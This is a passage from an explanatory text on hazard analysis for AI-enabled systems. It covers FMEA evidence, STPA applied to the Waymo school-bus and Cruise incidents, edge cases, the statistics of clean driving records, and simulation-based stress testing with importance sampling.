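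Later work has taken up parts of the audit. *Detecting Algorithmic Errors and Patient Harms for AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is the plan for a systematic review that will count how many randomised trials analysed errors or compared subgroups. *State of the AI* describes a radiology group that began writing a monitoring plan for each of its own algorithms in spring 2024, including an analysis of risks and hazards. The group checks its earlier estimates of how likely each problem was against what happens in the clinic. This addresses one of FMEA's main weaknesses, which is that nobody otherwise has to revisit the guesses behind the occurrence scores.

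### Two teams, one drug process

FMEA has been in use for over seventy years, but researchers have seldom tested whether it works. Some of the best evidence comes from English hospitals. In 2009 Shebl and colleagues recruited two teams of health professionals from two teaching hospitals in the same National Health Service trust. The teams separately analysed the use of two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin, from prescribing the drugs to monitoring the patient.

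Both teams divided the process into the same five main steps, and each listed 50 possible failures. Only 17 failures appeared on both lists, about a third of each. The teams also gave very different scores, so they would have set different priorities. A hospital that convened only one team would not have seen these differences.

This was a single comparison of two small teams, and only 14 of the 70 people invited took part. The hospitals belonged to the same trust but may still have differed in ways that made different failures likely.

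A researcher who watched staff at work for two weeks found that the teams had described the main steps correctly. Their lists of failures matched less well with the trust's incident reports from January 2006 to January 2009. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of a type that the teams had foreseen. Seven of the other nine involved doses that staff had failed to give. This was the most commonly reported problem, and neither team had listed it. The remaining two involved a prescription for the wrong route, such as by mouth instead of into a vein.

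The teams' scores did not match the reports either. The teams expected most of the failures to happen at least once a month, while staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them about once a year. The teams also predicted more serious harm than the reports recorded.

The mismatch in frequency is weak evidence against the teams, because hospital staff report only a small share of incidents. Shebl and colleagues cite one study in which reporting systems picked up about 6% of the harmful events found by a review of patient records. The teams' higher estimates could easily have been closer to the truth. But underreporting can't explain the missed doses, because those incidents were in the database and the teams could have found them there.

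More recent evidence also suggests that the lists are incomplete. *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* describes asking several language models for possible failures in an automated radiotherapy planning system that people had already analysed with FMEA. The models produced 190 suggestions. After the researchers removed 44 that were meaningless or irrelevant and 67 duplicates, 79 new failure modes remained. Most had low scores, and a plausible suggestion may still describe a failure that never happens, but extending the list took little effort.

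### Is the discussion worth having?

Defenders of FMEA can accept most of these criticisms and still recommend it, because they see the table mainly as a way to get people from different fields to think through a system together. Liu and colleagues write that FMEA's benefit is to start and guide critical thinking, and that it can't certify a system as acceptable or anticipate every risk. Torc quotes Paul Schmitt, one of the creators of the ML FMEA, as saying that his favourite benefit is the shared language it gives machine learning engineers and safety experts.

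In *Failure mode and effects analysis: too little for too much?*, Dean Franklin, Shebl and Barber (2012) advise against using the method to rank failures by numerical score, but say that mapping a process with people from several professions seems valuable. They object that a hospital can hold that discussion without spending hours on scoring. Scoring can even do harm if a team tries to lower its scores instead of making patients safer.

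None of these studies compared FMEA with an ordinary meeting of the same people, so the benefit of its structure is plausible but unproven. The discussion can also become a formality. A team at the medical device company described one of its rows as a "paperwork exercise" because everyone knew before filling it in that no action would follow.

The defence is most convincing where knowledge is divided between people who seldom talk to each other. In the school-bus case, the engineers who changed the prediction method may have known little about how the planner treated priority vehicles, and the planner's engineers may not have known what was changing. Asking both groups together "what else uses this output?" could have brought this knowledge together. The English study suggests also having a second team do the analysis independently. In that study, a second team would have added 33 failures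 to the first team's 50, though neither team would have thought of the missed doses.

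## Unsafe control actions and STPA

*System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA) is a method built around questions about how parts work together, such as "what else uses this output?" Nancy Leveson, an aerospace engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed it from the theory of accidents she set out in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*. Her premise is that an accident can happen even when every part does what its designers intended.

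### When every part works

In September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in a crosswind on a wet runway. Some systems that slow an aircraft after landing are dangerous in flight, so the software checked for signs that the aircraft was on the ground. It required a load of 6.3 tons on each main landing gear leg, or wheels turning at 72 knots or more, depending on the system. The crosswind brought one side down first, and the wheels slid over the water instead of spinning up. Reverse thrust did not deploy for nine seconds, by which time the aircraft was 1,525 metres along a 2,800-metre runway. Two people died and 51 were seriously injured. Thomas (2018), who wrote the STPA handbook with Leveson, notes that the software operated exactly as designed. Airbus later lowered the required load to 2 tons.

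Engineers who tested the sensors, software and brakes separately, each against its own specification, would have passed all three, even though the 6.3-ton threshold could fairly be called a design fault. *System safety engineering* (2014), an essay on Leveson's work, quotes her conclusion: "Safety is a system property, not a component property".

STPA treats safety as a control problem. A *controller* is anything that gives commands, such as a program, a pilot or a company. It acts on a *controlled process*, such as an aircraft, and receives feedback from it. The controller has a *process model*, which is its belief about the state of the world. In software, this belief is only a stored value or an internal state. The controller selects a command that suits the belief by following its rules, which Thomas calls the control algorithm.

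At Warsaw, the process model showed the aircraft as airborne when it was on the runway. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives an example of the opposite error. A spacecraft's legs vibrate as they unfold during descent, a sensor registers the vibration as a touchdown, and the computer disables the thrusters while the craft is still in the air. In both cases the command was appropriate for the state in the process model, but that state was wrong. Making the touchdown check easier to pass would have helped at Warsaw, but it would make the spacecraft's error more likely.

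### The four steps

The handbook by Leveson and Thomas divides the analysis into four steps:

1. Define the losses that matter, such as deaths or damage, and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the *control structure*, a diagram of who or what commands what, and of the feedback that comes back.
3. Go through each command and find the contexts in which it would be unsafe.
4. Work out *loss scenarios*, which explain how each unsafe command could come about, or how a safe command could fail to take effect.

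The third step is the most distinctive. An *unsafe control action* is one that leads to a hazard in a particular context, given bad enough surroundings. There are four types:

- The controller does not give a command that safety requires.
- It gives a command that is harmful in that context.
- It gives a command too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It stops a continuing command too soon, or applies it for too long.

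STPA's types of unsafe control action resemble HAZOP's guide words, but in STPA the analyst must always state the context. "The car sets off early" would be an acceptable HAZOP entry, but an STPA analyst would have to add what was happening in the street.

### Resuming travel beside a school bus

For the school-bus case, suppose the losses are injury to people and delay to people who need to get somewhere, including ambulance crews. Two hazards could lead to them:

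- H1: The car moves past a school bus whose signals are active.
- H2: The car stands where it blocks other traffic.

Waymo had its rule about priority vehicles because of H2, even though H2 seems minor beside H1. An analyst who left out H2 would have trouble explaining why the car had any reason to move.

A rough control structure, based on what Waymo has said publicly, looks like this:

```
Waymo's engineers and managers
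   │  down: software releases, training for assistants
   │  up:   driving data, incident reports
   ▼
Remote assistant
   │  down: answers and advice
   │  up:   questions, a view of the scene
   ▼
Driving software
   │  down: stop, wait, resume travel
   │  up:   camera, radar and lidar data
   ▼
The car, the bus, the children and other traffic
```

STPA control diagrams conventionally place controllers with more authority higher up. The assistant's position is debatable because Waymo says the software can reject the assistant's advice. Drawing the assistant above the software at least prompts the analyst to consider what happens when the software accepts that advice.

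The command that matters most here is "resume travel". The table applies the four types to it.

| Type | When "resume travel" is unsafe | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The bus has gone and the street is clear, but the car stays | H2 |
| Given when harmful | The bus's stop arm is out | H1 |
| Wrong time or order | The car has asked for help and sets off before the answer arrives, with the signals active | H1 |
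| Applied too long | The arm was in when the car set off, the bus driver puts it out again, and the car keeps going | H1 |

The second row in full is "The driving software gives the command to resume travel while a school bus's stop arm is extended (H1)". The sentence follows a standard form, with a source, a type, a command, a context and a link to a hazard. It doesn't include the cause, and it would be equally true of a car with no faults.

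Causes come in the fourth step. At least four scenarios could lead to the car moving while the arm is out:

1. The process model contains the false belief that the car is blocking a priority vehicle. The bus has stopped on purpose, but the software gives the command that would suit a bus trying to get past.
2. The car really is blocking a priority vehicle, such as a city bus behind it. The belief is true, but the rules rank making way above waiting for the children.
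3. The process model contains the false belief that no school bus has its signals on.
4. The software correctly commands the car to wait, but the brakes don't hold.

The first scenario matches Waymo's account of autumn 2025, and the third matches the January event in Austin. An FMEA of the brakes would reveal the fourth.

The city bus scenario shows why Waymo's correction was a good one. A better prediction method could have removed the false belief, but the car would still have driven past children whenever it really was blocking another bus. Changing the ranking dealt with both problems. STPA also doesn't require the analyst to decide whether the original fault lay in the prediction method or in the old rule, because each has its own scenario.

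An STPA team would have had a better chance of finding the autumn failure in advance than an FMEA team that started from the new prediction method and had to think of the old priority rule. STPA starts from the command and asks what can trigger it, so the rule should come up. This works only if the control structure is detailed enough. If the diagram has a single box labelled "driving software" and nobody lists the rules inside it, an STPA team can miss the rule just as easily. Choosing "stop arm extended" as a context is also much easier now than it was in August 2025.

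### The remote assistant as a second controller

The remote assistant is also a controller, with its own process model and feedback. The relevant unsafe control action is "The remote assistant answers 'No' while a school bus's signals are active". The NTSB has not explained the assistant's answer in January, so the following scenarios are only possible explanations.

The assistant may have believed that the vehicle was not a school bus, or that it was a school bus with its signals off. The car's question covered both points, so a "No" would not show which one the assistant was denying. The feedback may have been poor or out of date. Four passenger cars had already driven past the bus as if its signals were off, which may also have misled the assistant.

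An analyst who studies the two controllers separately could easily miss another scenario. The assistant may assume that the software will check the answer against its own sensors, while the software treats the answer as the check. Both would be following reasonable procedures, but nobody would have verified that the arm is in.

### From unsafe actions to constraints

Negating an unsafe control action gives a *safety constraint*, a rule that the design must enforce. Here the obvious constraint is that the software must not resume travel while a school bus's signals are active, whatever else is waiting. Waymo made a similar correction in November.

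The constraint has a gap, though. It refers to the actual stop arm, and the software can respond only to its process model. A more usable version is that, once the car has stopped for what may be a school bus, it must wait until it has positive evidence that the signals are off. The default in doubtful cases then becomes waiting. The scenarios suggest further constraints:

- An assistant's "No" must not count as enough evidence while the car's own sensors still indicate a possible stop arm or flashing red lights.
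- The car must ask separately whether the vehicle is a school bus, whether its lights are flashing and whether its arm is out.
- An answer must expire after a few seconds, or as soon as the scene changes.
- After setting off, the software must keep checking for signals and stop if they appear.

An analyst should check each of these constraints against H2. The constraint on "No" could leave a car waiting indefinitely behind a parked school bus that its cameras have misread, and remote assistance presumably exists to solve this kind of problem. A second assistant could settle such cases, though this would add some delay.

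Constraints can work without a complete list of causes. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability* argues that engineers can often prevent whole classes of accident without predicting every scenario, and can limit the consequences of causes they have not identified. A rule that the car waits for positive evidence protects against some false beliefs that nobody has thought of, but not against one that itself counts as evidence, such as a camera system's firm but mistaken conclusion that the arm is in.

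Designers can sometimes keep a critical command from depending on a belief that may be wrong. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes a learned system that forecasts how leaking hydrogen will spread while a ship refuels. The system advises the operators, but a conventional emergency shutdown works independently of it, so a bad forecast cannot stop the shutdown. A robotaxi has no equally simple backup, because any backup would also need some form of perception to recognise a stop arm.

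### Pulling over with someone under the car

Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, had a much worse accident on 2 October 2023. In San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but struck her, and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

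Pulling over is usually sensible after a minor collision, because a car that stays in the lane blocks traffic and may be hit again. Cruise's recall report of November 2023 says the software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. Pulling over was the designed response to a side impact, but the car should have stayed still because a person was underneath it.

In STPA's terms, the unsafe control action is "The driving software gives the command to pull over while a person is under the car". In one loss scenario, the software's process model has the wrong location for the impact. In another, the process model cannot represent a person under the car, so it drops anyone who disappears from view after an impact. Exponent, an engineering firm that reconstructed the collision for a law firm Cruise had hired, found that the pedestrian's feet and lower legs remained visible to one of the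 side cameras. The software detected her legs briefly but did not keep tracking her. Feedback was therefore available, but it did not correct the process model.

A suitable constraint is that, after any collision that may involve a person, the car must not move until the software or a human has established where that person is. The software can follow this constraint even if it misclassifies the impact, provided it recognises that the collision may have involved a person, which should have been possible here.

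In both the Cruise and Waymo cases, a command meant to keep the car out of other people's way (H2) caused a more serious hazard in a context the designers had not provided for. Checking every command against every hazard is tedious, but an analyst would find such conflicts that way, without needing to know how common the context is. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might recur once in 10 million to 100 million miles, so a company could easily drive several million miles without one.

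### Does STPA find more than other methods?

The handbook claims that in every comparison, STPA found all the causal scenarios that older methods found, and many more. Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues (2023) point out in *Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System* that the handbook gives no direct references for this.

Several studies favour STPA. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) summarise some of them in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*. In one, an analysis of a procedure that lets aircraft change altitude over oceans produced 19 safety requirements missing from the official documents. In another, on a Japanese cargo spacecraft, STPA identified all the causes that the earlier fault tree analysis had found, and others in software and system design. But Sulaman and colleagues note that earlier comparisons with methods such as FMEA came from people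 who had presented STPA or helped to develop it. Zikrullah, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation*, preferred STPA to functional hazard analysis.

Sulaman and colleagues' own comparison was less favourable to STPA. They tested the methods on a forward collision avoidance system, which warns a driver of an obstacle and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. One researcher had already analysed the system with STPA, and another then applied FMEA without seeing the results. STPA produced 22 hazards and FMEA 21, in roughly the same time.

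The paper reports 13 hazards found by both methods, nine found only by STPA and eight found only by FMEA. However, its table of matches lists 11 found only by STPA. The figures differ because two STPA hazards each match two FMEA hazards, so 11 STPA entries correspond to 13 FMEA entries. Counting each hazard once gives a total of 30, of which STPA found 22 and FMEA found 19.

The hazards that only FMEA found are direct evidence against the handbook's claim. One of them, a failure to switch from automatic to manual braking, had the highest risk priority number in the FMEA. STPA did show some of the expected advantages. It gave more detailed causes, and two of the hazards that only it found involved interactions between components, while none of the FMEA-only hazards did. But a difference of two hazards is small, and with one analyst per method, it could reflect the analysts as much as the methods.

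Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) designed the study in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* to reduce that problem. They divided 21 students at random into three groups of seven. Each group analysed three systems (train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system) and used a different method on each, so that each group used every method once and each system was analysed once with every method. The groups produced nine reports in total.

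| Method | Mean share of the safety requirements | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 88 minutes |

The differences in share were statistically significant, and STPA also covered the most types of requirement. The STPA groups took longer, but they still produced slightly more per minute than the FMEA groups.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first measure "recall", which normally means the share of all relevant items that a method finds. But the three shares add up to 100%, and the sum would have been higher if two methods had found the same requirement and the total had counted it once. Either the methods never overlapped, which is hard to believe, or the total includes duplicates. The 44% is therefore the STPA groups' share of the requirements on all the lists, not the share of all relevant requirements that they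 found. The measure also doesn't show how important their requirements were. The students had little experience of safety analysis, so the result may not hold for professionals.

Heikkilä and colleagues compared STPA with HAZOP on a design for autonomous machines that carry containers around a port and share the roads with trucks and pedestrians. Three researchers used STPA and two used HAZOP. The teams took about the same time and found mostly similar scenarios, largely because many of the problems involved commands that came late or in the wrong order, which analysts are prompted to look for in both methods.

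The main difference was that HAZOP looks for departures from the design, so it offers little help when a machine works as designed and still causes a hazard. STPA can deal with such cases. Heikkilä and colleagues concluded that STPA complements HAZOP and could possibly replace it, but that this needs more research.

Counting is even less reliable when the methods produce different kinds of item. *An Integrated Model-Based Safety Analysis of Stall Warning and Protection Systems* (Nanda, Jahagirdar and Erabhovi, 2026) applied three methods to a system that warns pilots of a stall and can push the aircraft's nose down. A functional hazard assessment identified eight failure conditions, fault trees identified 12 minimal cut sets, and STPA identified 31 unsafe control actions. The last two totals are not directly comparable, because a cut set is a combination of causes, while an unsafe control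 action may have many causes or none yet identified.

A better figure is nine, the number of the 31 that appeared in neither of the other analyses, but even that may be too high. Nanda and colleagues credit two timing problems to STPA alone. In one of them, the system doesn't tell the pilot during extreme manoeuvres that its measurement of the wing's angle to the airflow is wrong. Their functional hazard assessment already lists an unreported error in that angle and rates it catastrophic, so STPA didn't find a new hazard here, though it usefully added the circumstances.

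Taken together, these studies support using STPA alongside an older method. They do not show that it makes the older methods unnecessary.

### Effort, judgement and missing numbers

Studies differ on whether STPA takes more effort than other methods. The students took 116 minutes for STPA, which was 28 minutes more than for fault trees and close to the two-hour limit for each session. Nanda and colleagues found that STPA required the most modelling of their three methods. The experienced researchers in the other two comparisons noticed no major difference in time. Much of the extra work may come from learning the method, since Heikkilä and colleagues found that participants needed a much deeper understanding of STPA than of HAZOP.

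STPA also depends heavily on the analyst's judgement. The control structure is a simplification, and Heikkilä and colleagues found it hard to tell whether it included all the necessary elements at the right level of detail. The fourth step, building scenarios, has less guidance than the others, and Sulaman and colleagues rated it hard. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, says new practitioners can get stuck there and proposes a more formal way to construct scenarios and look for gaps.

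None of these comparisons had two teams independently apply STPA to the same system, as the English hospital study did with FMEA. STPA's fixed types and sentence forms may make its results more consistent than FMEA's, but the studies above can't show whether they do.

A more basic limitation is that STPA doesn't produce probabilities. It can identify "resume travel while the stop arm is out" and "stay after the bus has gone" as unsafe control actions, but it doesn't show how often either happens or which to fix first. A company with 100 unsafe control actions and time to deal with 20 needs another way to choose. Supporters can reply that a made-up probability is worse than none, and that engineers rarely have good failure rates for software. That is a fair reason to leave numbers out of the search for hazards, but other decisions need them, such as whether a robotaxi is safe enough to carry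 passengers.

Nanda and colleagues suggest using STPA to find the unsafe actions, functional hazard assessment to rate their severity, and fault trees to check whether the system meets its reliability targets. In the school bus example, an unsafe control action could become the top event of a fault tree.

Learned software makes the fourth step harder. An engineer can look up what a conventional program has stored about a bus, but if one large network turns camera images directly into a path, there may be no single stored value for "the car is blocking a priority vehicle". The analyst may then have to infer the belief from tests, for example by replaying the same scene with the arm out and with it in. The first three steps still work because they concern commands and contexts.

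### A robot that supports patients during mammography

Some people with limited upper-body strength cannot hold the awkward positions that X-ray breast screening requires, and staff cannot hold them up during the exposure because of the radiation. MammoBot, a research prototype from the University of York, is meant to support such patients with two robotic arms. It estimates their posture from thermal images and adjusts its force using sensors in its wrists.

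In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) analysed the planned procedure with radiographers, roboticists and other specialists. They used SHARD, a variant of HAZOP, to study technical and procedural deviations, and STPA to study what the radiographer and patient might do. STPA produced 35 unsafe control actions and seven common user errors, such as trusting the automation too much. They also rated the severity of each unsafe control action, which STPA doesn't require, and put 19 of the 35 in the highest category.

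Many of the problems are ordinary actions taken at the wrong moment. A radiographer may trigger the X-ray before the patient's posture is stable, exposing the patient to radiation for a useless image. A patient may move away before the robot's arms have returned to their resting position. Both can happen without any component failing, and the person may have a reasonable but false belief about what the robot is doing.

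The two analyses led to eight new safety requirements and changes to existing ones. Three of the new requirements came from SHARD alone, three from STPA alone and two from both. One of the two that came from both says that after any interruption or unexpected movement, the system must recheck the patient's posture, the planned path and the patient's readiness before it resumes. A robotaxi that had stopped for a school bus could use a similar rule. Stefanakos and colleagues based the analysis on a model of the procedure and on expert opinion, so nobody yet knows how well the requirements would work in a clinic.

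They also applied STPA only to the people. The robot gives commands too, and its command to make the arms less rigid should be analysed the same way. A revised requirement has the system do this automatically when it detects that the patient is uncomfortable, and a new one moves the arms to a "low-force, low-rigidity safe posture" after a fault. Both are sensible if the patient can sit unaided, but a patient who is leaning on the arms could lose her balance. The SHARD table lists this danger for the robot's release of a patient at the end of a session, and recommends checking first that she is stable. Neither requirement, as worded, includes that check.

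## Edge cases and the search for them

Fault trees, FMEA and STPA all depend on somebody thinking of the right context, such as a city bus waiting behind a car that has stopped for a school bus. Engineers also look for contexts nobody has thought of, either by driving many miles and observing what happens or by having a program search for failures in a simulator.

### Rare, extreme and new situations

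An *edge case* is a rare situation, or a rare combination of ordinary ones, that the system must handle but might not. People also often use the term for other things.

| Term | Meaning | Example with a school bus |
|---|---|---|
| Edge case | A rare situation or combination that the system must handle and may not | A city bus comes up behind a car that is waiting for a school bus |
| Corner case | Two or more conditions at their limits at once | The sun is as low, and the bus as far away, as the design allows |
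| Rare event | Anything that seldom happens, whether or not it is difficult | A bus painted for a parade drives by with its signals off |
| Novel event | An event of a kind that the system's makers have never recorded | A district fits its buses with a new type of stop arm |

Combinations are especially hard to list. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, by Koopman, gives the example of a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the person is a pedestrian, and a car should stop and then go when the way is clear. If the person is holding the pole up, the person is a construction worker, and the car must wait until the worker turns the sign. Koopman also describes slowing down for a dog in the road and a person at the roadside because something about the scene seemed odd. The dog was on its hind legs, straining against a leash that Koopman could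 not see, and a car driving between the two would have caught the leash.

Koopman defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, even if it is common in the world. Tech Brew (2026) uses the more usual meaning, and reports that Waymo's trouble with school buses doesn't count as an edge case because school buses are common. Koopman's definition is a useful reminder that training data can lack situations people find ordinary. But he also concludes that, equipment defects aside, every mistake an autonomous car makes is by definition an edge case. This goes too far, because Waymo's account of autumn 2025 involves a badly ranked rule, which a car can have however many school buses are in its training data.

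### What a clean record can show

Suppose a system gets through *n* independent trials without a failure. Its failure rate may be zero, or it may have a small failure rate and have been lucky. If the chance of failure in each trial is *p*, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

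The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. In the invented fault tree for the school bus, the car illegally passed the bus in about 4 of 10,000 encounters. To show that the true rate is lower, a company would need about 7,500 encounters without an illegal pass, which a large fleet could record in months.

Deaths are much rarer. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied the same reasoning to the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars running day and night at an average of 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

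Estimating the death rate takes even longer than putting an upper limit on it. Estimating it to within 20% with 95% confidence requires observing about 96 deaths. If autonomous cars had the same death rate as human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

Kalra and Paddock wanted to know whether a company could demonstrate safety before selling the technology to the public. In a mailing-list exchange called *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, one contributor asked why the fleet should have only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The arithmetic is right, but a fleet of that size would consist largely of cars the public was already using.

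Waymo's fleet has now covered about the shorter distance, 275 million miles. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, compared with 220.6 million through March. At that pace, the fleet would have passed 275 million in early July.

This doesn't pass Kalra and Paddock's test, because Waymo's main comparison combines deaths with serious injuries. Its figures imply about 3 such crashes, regardless of fault, where human drivers would have had about 58. That is strong evidence about serious crashes on surface streets but weaker evidence about deaths alone.

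The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same. Waymo's cars began driving away from school buses after a software release, and the miles driven before it could not have revealed the problem. If the count had to restart at every release, Waymo would need to run one version unchanged for about 16 months at its spring 2026 pace. Restarting the count each time is too strict, since most of the software carries over from one version to the next, but the mileage alone is not enough to work out how much of the old evidence still applies.

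### Many kinds of surprise

A test fleet also finds problems that engineers can fix, but fixing them may not make the cars steadily safer as the miles add up. Koopman (2018) illustrated this with two imaginary worlds. In both, a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and the company tests for a billion miles.

| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of each kind | Once in 100 million miles | Once in 100 billion miles |
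| Surprises during the test | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Kinds that turn up | All of them, about 10 times each | About 1% of them |
| Miles between surprises after engineers fix every kind they saw | Practically unlimited | 1.01 million |

With 100,000 kinds of situation, the engineers make about 1,000 perfect repairs and the car is hardly any safer. Nearly all the risk comes from situations that did not turn up in testing, each too rare to matter alone. Statisticians call such a distribution *heavy-tailed*. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman warned that a heavy tail could make a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing ineffective.

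Koopman's slides suggest, with a question mark, that the real world looks like this. Whether it does depends partly on what a repair does. The example assumes that each kind of surprise needs its own repair. Suppose instead that the 100,000 kinds fall into 1,000 families of 100, and that a repair for one member works for the whole family. A car that learns to stay behind any object it can't identify, for example, does not need separate repairs for mattresses and ladders. The same billion miles would then reveal about 63% of the families, and repairing those would raise the distance between surprises to about 2.7 million miles.

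Repairs may also achieve less than the example assumes. Koopman's later essay cites a school district that tried without success to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He speculates that the cause is end-to-end learning, in which one network handles most of the processing from camera to steering, because this makes it hard to know which new training examples will correct an unwanted behaviour.

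### Estimating what nobody has seen

A company can estimate from its own records how much of the tail it has yet to meet. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked out the method while breaking German codes in the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next event will be of an unseen kind is:

number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ total number of events

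Suppose a fleet has logged 1,000 surprises and 40 kinds appear only once in the log. The estimate is 40/1,000, or 4%.

This works because each event in the log can be compared with the other 999. An event's kind is missing from the others exactly when that kind occurred once, which is true of 40 events, so about 4% of events are new when compared with a log of this size. If surprises come once in a million miles, a new kind should appear about once in 25 million miles.

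The estimate would be very different in Koopman's two worlds. With 100 kinds, hardly any would have occurred just once after a billion miles, so the estimate would be close to zero. With 100,000 kinds, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises would be the only one of their kind, so the estimate would be 99%. A company that records its surprises carefully can therefore tell whether its tail is heavy.

The estimate depends on how the company sorts events into kinds. An analyst who separates ladders from mattresses will find more kinds that occur only once than one who files every blocked lane under "obstruction". A reasonable rule would be to put two events in the same category only if one repair would deal with both. The estimate also assumes that future driving resembles past driving, so it is of little use for a new city or the first snow. It covers how often new kinds of event occur, but not how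 much harm they do.

### Searching a simulator for failures

A program can create rare situations in a simulator instead of waiting for a fleet to encounter them. *Falsification* is a search for a case in which a system violates a requirement. The search usually scores how close each run came to a violation, for example by measuring the smallest gap between the car and a pedestrian. An optimisation program then varies the conditions to shrink the gap until it reaches zero or time runs out.

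*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) contrasts falsification with formal verification, which can prove that no violation exists in a mathematical model but has trouble with large systems. Falsification works on much larger systems, but failing to find a violation doesn't prove that the system is safe.

Falsification can also produce failures that are of no use to anyone. Lee and colleagues point out that an oncoming car can always swerve into one's lane at the last moment, so a search for any collision will find one. They wanted the *most likely* failure, and devised *adaptive stress testing* to look for it. The method uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect the highest total reward. Here the learning program controls the car's surroundings:

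1. At each moment, the program chooses a disturbance, such as an error in a sensor reading or a pedestrian's next step.
2. The simulator moves forward and the car's software responds.
3. The program receives the logarithm of the disturbance's probability as its reward. This is a larger penalty for less likely disturbances.
4. If the run ends in a failure, the program receives a fixed bonus. If it ends without one, the program loses points according to how far the run was from a failure.

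The logarithms make the program favour likely sequences of events, because adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. Suppose one route to a failure needs two disturbances that each have a probability of 1 in 100. Their logarithms add up to about −9.2. Another route needs a single disturbance with a probability of 1 in a million, whose logarithm is about −13.8. The program favours the first route, even though more things have to go wrong.

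Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions and gives instructions for avoiding them. They could not see the software's internal workings, so they used a search that controlled the random numbers driving the simulation and detected near misses. Researchers later applied the method to cars. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that deep reinforcement learning, which uses a neural network to choose the disturbances, found likelier failures than the earlier search method and did so more efficiently.

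Distance from failure is harder to define for the school bus. A simulated pedestrian can be two metres from the car or one, so the program can measure whether its search is getting closer to a collision. A car waiting for a bus stays still until a rule triggers it to move, so its behaviour doesn't show how close it is to failure. An engineer with access to the planner could measure how narrowly "wait" outranked "make way". Without some such measure, the program has almost nothing to guide its search.

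A variant of the method, *differential* adaptive stress testing, suits the autumn failure better. It runs two versions of a system side by side and looks for likely events in which only the new version fails. Waymo could have used it to compare the August 2025 release with its predecessor, and would have had a good chance of finding the problem if the simulator included school buses that stop and stay stopped.

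### Estimating a rate from failures made common

An example of a failure helps an engineer fix it, but doesn't show how often it would happen. One way to estimate that is to run the simulator under ordinary conditions and count the failures. This may use up almost the whole test budget on safe cases, according to *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, an article from DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment.

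Suppose the true failure rate *p* is one in a million runs. If engineers estimate it from *n* runs, the typical random error, as a fraction of *p*, is about 1/√(*np*). To reduce that error to 10%, they need to see about 100 failures, which takes about 100 million runs.

*Importance sampling* reduces the number by making failures common and then correcting for having done so. The engineers draw conditions *x* from a new distribution *g*, chosen to produce more failures, instead of the natural distribution *f*. The estimate is:

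failure rate ≈ (1/*n*) × Σ *I*(*xᵢ*) × *f*(*xᵢ*)/*g*(*xᵢ*)

Here *I*(*xᵢ*) is 1 if run *i* fails and 0 if it doesn't, and *f*/*g* is the run's weight. If the new distribution makes a condition 1,000 times more common than in nature, a failure under that condition counts as one-thousandth of a failure.

DNV uses the example of a car following another, which becomes dangerous if the leader brakes abruptly. Suppose a single number for how sharply the leader slows follows a bell curve, and the follower crashes whenever that number is more than 4.75 standard deviations above average, which happens about once in a million runs. If the curve is instead centred on 4.75, half of the runs end in a crash. Each crash is then given a weight, which is about 1/80,000 for a crash right at the threshold and smaller for one after harder braking. Given how much these weights vary, about 540 runs give the same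 precision as 100 million runs with the original curve.

That case is close to ideal because the engineers knew exactly where the crashes were. Suppose the software also crashes, equally rarely, at the opposite end of the curve, when the leader accelerates very hard. The true rate is now two in a million. The shifted distribution will almost never produce such an acceleration, so the engineers will still estimate about one in a million, with a calculated error of about 10%. They couldn't tell from the output that their estimate is half the true rate.

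Shuo Feng and colleagues combined learning and importance sampling in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023). They trained the simulated traffic around a car to make dangerous manoeuvres at chosen moments. Most moments of driving have no bearing on safety, so they removed those from the training data. They then tested a real autonomous car among simulated vehicles on a highway track and an urban track. The method measured the car's safety 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary driving in the same traffic would have. The safety estimates still depend on the model of how other drivers naturally behave.

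### Generating failures

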